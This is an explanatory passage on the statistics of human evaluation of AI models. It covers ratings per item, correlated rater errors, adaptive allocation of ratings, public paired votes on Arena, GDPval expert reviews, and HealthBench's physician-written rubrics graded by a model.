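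Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, mostly favour more ratings per item. They simulated ratings that resembled real datasets, including one of social media comments that people had rated for toxicity. They compared two simulated models, one that answers as the human population does and one that does the same with some added error. They then asked which split of the budget between items and ratings per item gave the lowest p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good. On their main measure, plans with as many as 100 ratings per item could beat plans with fewer. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item.

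Two later studies from the same group used categorical ratings, such as "safe" and "unsafe". Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, again simulated the ratings, while Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ones.

| Study | What the evaluation measures | Best number of ratings per item |
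|---|---|---|
| Riley and colleagues | Ranking by average error score | 1 (tested against 2) |
| Homan and colleagues | Distance from the average human rating of each item | Up to about 100 |
| Homan and colleagues | Share of items on which one model is closer to people | Few, with more items |
| Pandita and colleagues (2025) | Match with the most common label | 1 or 2 on four sets of labels, 100 on the fifth |
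| Pandita and colleagues (2025) | Distance from the full spread of labels | 40 to 240 |
| Pandita and colleagues (2026) | Match with the most common label | 1 for toxic comments, 40 for chatbot safety |
| Pandita and colleagues (2026) | Distance from the full spread of labels | 20 for toxic comments, 100 for chatbot safety |

### Does disagreement explain the conflict?

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend spending on more items to check a model against the majority's view, and on more raters per item, often more than ten, to capture the range of opinion. By this reasoning, Riley and colleagues needed only one rating per item because they were estimating average quality, while the other studies needed more because they also measured disagreement.

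This fits the rows on the full spread of labels. One rating can't show whether people are divided over a comment, and three can show only a few possible splits. But some other results don't fit. Matching the most common label ignores disagreement, yet for chatbot safety it was most efficient with 40 ratings per conversation. Homan and colleagues' main measure compares averages, and it still favoured many ratings.

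A better explanation is that rating errors cancel in some measures and not in others. Suppose the true average rating on every item is 3 for humans, 3 for model A and 3.5 for model B, and that individual ratings from both people and models have a variance of 2. In a plain average over many items, ratings that are too high offset ratings that are too low, so the gap of 0.5 appears however the ratings are spread across items. Distances can't be negative, so their errors don't cancel this way. With one rating per item, the average distance from the human rating is about 1.60 for A and 1.65 for B, because noise hides nearly all of the difference. With 25 ratings per item, the distances are 0.32 and 0.54. If people and models each give 2,500 ratings in total, B's disadvantage is about 1.6 standard errors with one rating per item and more than 5 with 25.

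The studies also differ in what people judge. Riley and colleagues' translators rated the systems' outputs. In the other three studies, people labelled comments or conversations, and the simulated models' task was to reproduce those labels. K included the models' responses as well as the people's, so some of the benefit of a larger K comes from sampling the models more often. Ranking chatbots by average answer quality is more like the translation study, while testing a toxicity filter is more like the others.

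These studies don't fully settle the question. Riley and colleagues had only three ratings per document and compared only one with two, so they couldn't have found a benefit at 25. In the 2026 study, 100 was the highest number tested. The best number of ratings also depends on the statistic. For the full spread of labels, the 2025 study found the lowest p-values with 40 to 240 ratings per item but the narrowest confidence intervals with 1 to 8.

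Korn and Welty's encouraging figure of about 1,000 ratings in total may also be too low for detecting small faults in a model. In the main results behind it, model B's answers were 30 percent noise, which is a large fault. Homan and colleagues studied smaller faults and concluded that reliable tests may take 25,000 to 50,000 ratings.

### Raters who carry their habits with them

The variance formula assumes that the errors in different ratings are independent. But raters have habits, and someone who scores half a point too low will do so on all 200 items. Adding items won't remove that error if the same few people judge them.

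The 2026 study by Pandita and colleagues measured the effect with data that identified each rater. In the toxic-comment data, groups of raters had rated comments in batches of 20. When the simulation kept those groups together instead of treating each rating as independent, comparing models on the most common label required 2,500 ratings rather than 500. Studies that ignore who gave which rating therefore make an evaluation look more precise than it is.

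When researchers compare models, they can cancel out much of this error by having the same person rate every system's translation of a document, so that a harsh rater lowers all the scores together. This requires no extra ratings, and in Riley and colleagues' study it roughly doubled the stability of the German rankings compared with assigning translations without any grouping.

### Spending more on the leading models

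Evaluators usually give every model the same number of ratings, including models that are clearly out of the running. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, shift effort towards the leaders while the evaluation is under way:

1. Rate every model on the same five items.
2. Rank the models by their average scores so far.
3. Draw one model at random, with a probability proportional to 1/rank, and rate it on its next item.
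4. Update the ranking and return to step 3.

With four models, the current leader gets 48 percent of the new ratings and the others get 24, 16 and 12 percent, so a good model that starts badly can still recover.

The researchers replayed 37 past translation campaigns with a total of 290,000 human evaluations. To measure how well each method recovered the final ranking, they used a correlation that gives most weight to the top places. Averaged over different budgets, the correlation was 0.924 for equal allocation and 0.951 for the adaptive method. It was also 0.951 for an unrealistic method with access to the final ranking before each choice.

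That measure favours the adaptive method by design. In a field of 15, it penalizes swapping the top two models about 11,000 times as heavily as swapping the bottom two. The method gains precision at the top of the ranking by giving it up lower down. This suits a developer choosing a model to release, but not a researcher who wants to know how every model performs.

Uneven sampling can also be unfair. If evaluators start with the hardest items, a model with few ratings has faced only hard ones. Zouhar and colleagues correct for this by assuming

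score = model quality + item difficulty + noise

and using the fitted values to fill in the missing scores. With this correction, and with items ordered by difficulty per unit of cost, the adaptive method reached 0.962, compared with 0.942 for equal allocation in the same order.

These are simulations, but WMT, the annual translation competition that supplied the data, adopted adaptive sampling for its live human evaluation in 2026. In a live evaluation, raters' standards may shift as they see more output from strong models, a risk that can't be tested by replaying the data.

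### Public votes on paired answers

The best-known evaluation by quick votes is Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for the better one. Arena turns these votes into a public leaderboard. Because visitors choose the prompts, nearly every vote is on a new item. In the formula, K is therefore close to 1 and N is very large.

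In May 2025, Arena reported more than 3 million votes on over 400 public models, and in February 2026 it put the total at more than 5 million. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports 82 million votes and 700 million conversations by June 2026. If both vote counts measured the same thing, the total would have grown about sixteenfold in four months, so Arena's own figure is safer to use.

A vote can take seconds, but reading two 300-word answers in full takes nearly two and a half minutes at 250 words a minute. People can vote without finishing either answer or checking any facts.

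With many votes, evaluators can detect small differences in preference. About 2,400 votes between two models give a margin of error of 2 percentage points, enough to tell a 52 percent win rate (a lead of about 14 Elo points) from an even split. The votes don't record why the leader won. Voters also reward some qualities that have little to do with accuracy, such as the headings and lists that Movva and colleagues found raised an answer's chances of winning.

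In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as by preference. The following month, it added automatic scores for models that don't yet have enough human votes. These scores are predictions calibrated to be useful until enough votes arrive, so a new model's first rating may not come from people.

Developers can also exploit a public leaderboard. By May 2025, Arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests of models. If a developer privately tests ten equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average by luck alone. Fresh votes after release would remove that advantage, but not the advantage of picking the version whose style voters like best. Zouhar and colleagues warn that private testing and uneven sampling can distort rankings, and call for full transparency when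 public arenas sample adaptively.

### Long reviews by experts

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) takes the opposite approach. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering design. Other professionals in the same field then compared the models' work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

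In an hour, a reviewer can open a spreadsheet, check its formulas and notice that a total leaves out a month. Reviewers can also explain their choices, so the results can reveal faults as well as rank models. But expert reviewers' time is expensive. The public part of GDPval has 220 tasks, and one comparison on each gives a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points. Matching the 2-point margin from 2,400 public votes would take more than 2,400 hours of expert time.

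Even careful reviewers disagree. In GDPval, two experts gave the same verdict 71 percent of the time. Reviewers aren't told who produced each piece of work, but a model's writing style may still reveal which is the machine's. Each task also comes with complete instructions and requires one finished product, so the reviews miss faults that would appear when a client changes the brief halfway through.

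Several reviews per item are most likely to be worthwhile when each task takes an expert hours to create, at least while few models are tested on the same tasks.

### Rubrics that experts write once

Experts can cover more answers in the same time if they write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and leave the grading to someone else. The invented rubric below scores the two answers about the most common gases in the atmosphere.

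| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names nitrogen and oxygen as the top two | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Names argon as the third | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Gives the share of all three | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| States something false | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Includes irrelevant material | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total out of 10 | | −2 | 8 |

Both answers miss the third criterion's points because of what they leave out.

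OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) applies this method to 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads each new answer and decides which criteria it meets. The score for a conversation is

points earned / total of all positive points

The physicians' work is done once, so testing another model requires only computing time. This lets HealthBench check thousands of answers for specific medical faults, which would be far too expensive if physicians had to read every answer. On a subset of criteria, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1, the grader, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The grader is therefore a reasonable substitute for one physician, but it is also about as prone to error.

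HealthBench's 48,562 criteria make its scores look more precise than they are. Criteria for the same conversation are related, since an answer that misreads the question will probably fail several at once. The effective sample size is therefore closer to the 5,000 conversations than to the number of criteria. Miller shows how much this can matter with a reading test that asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44, and accounting for shared passages raised it to 1.34.

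Rubrics can also distort scores. A long answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, and a developer who trains on a published rubric can raise the score without improving care. If a physician writes a criterion that rewards outdated advice, every model that gives better advice loses points. Grading each answer several times would reduce the grader's random errors, but it wouldn't correct the physician's mistake.
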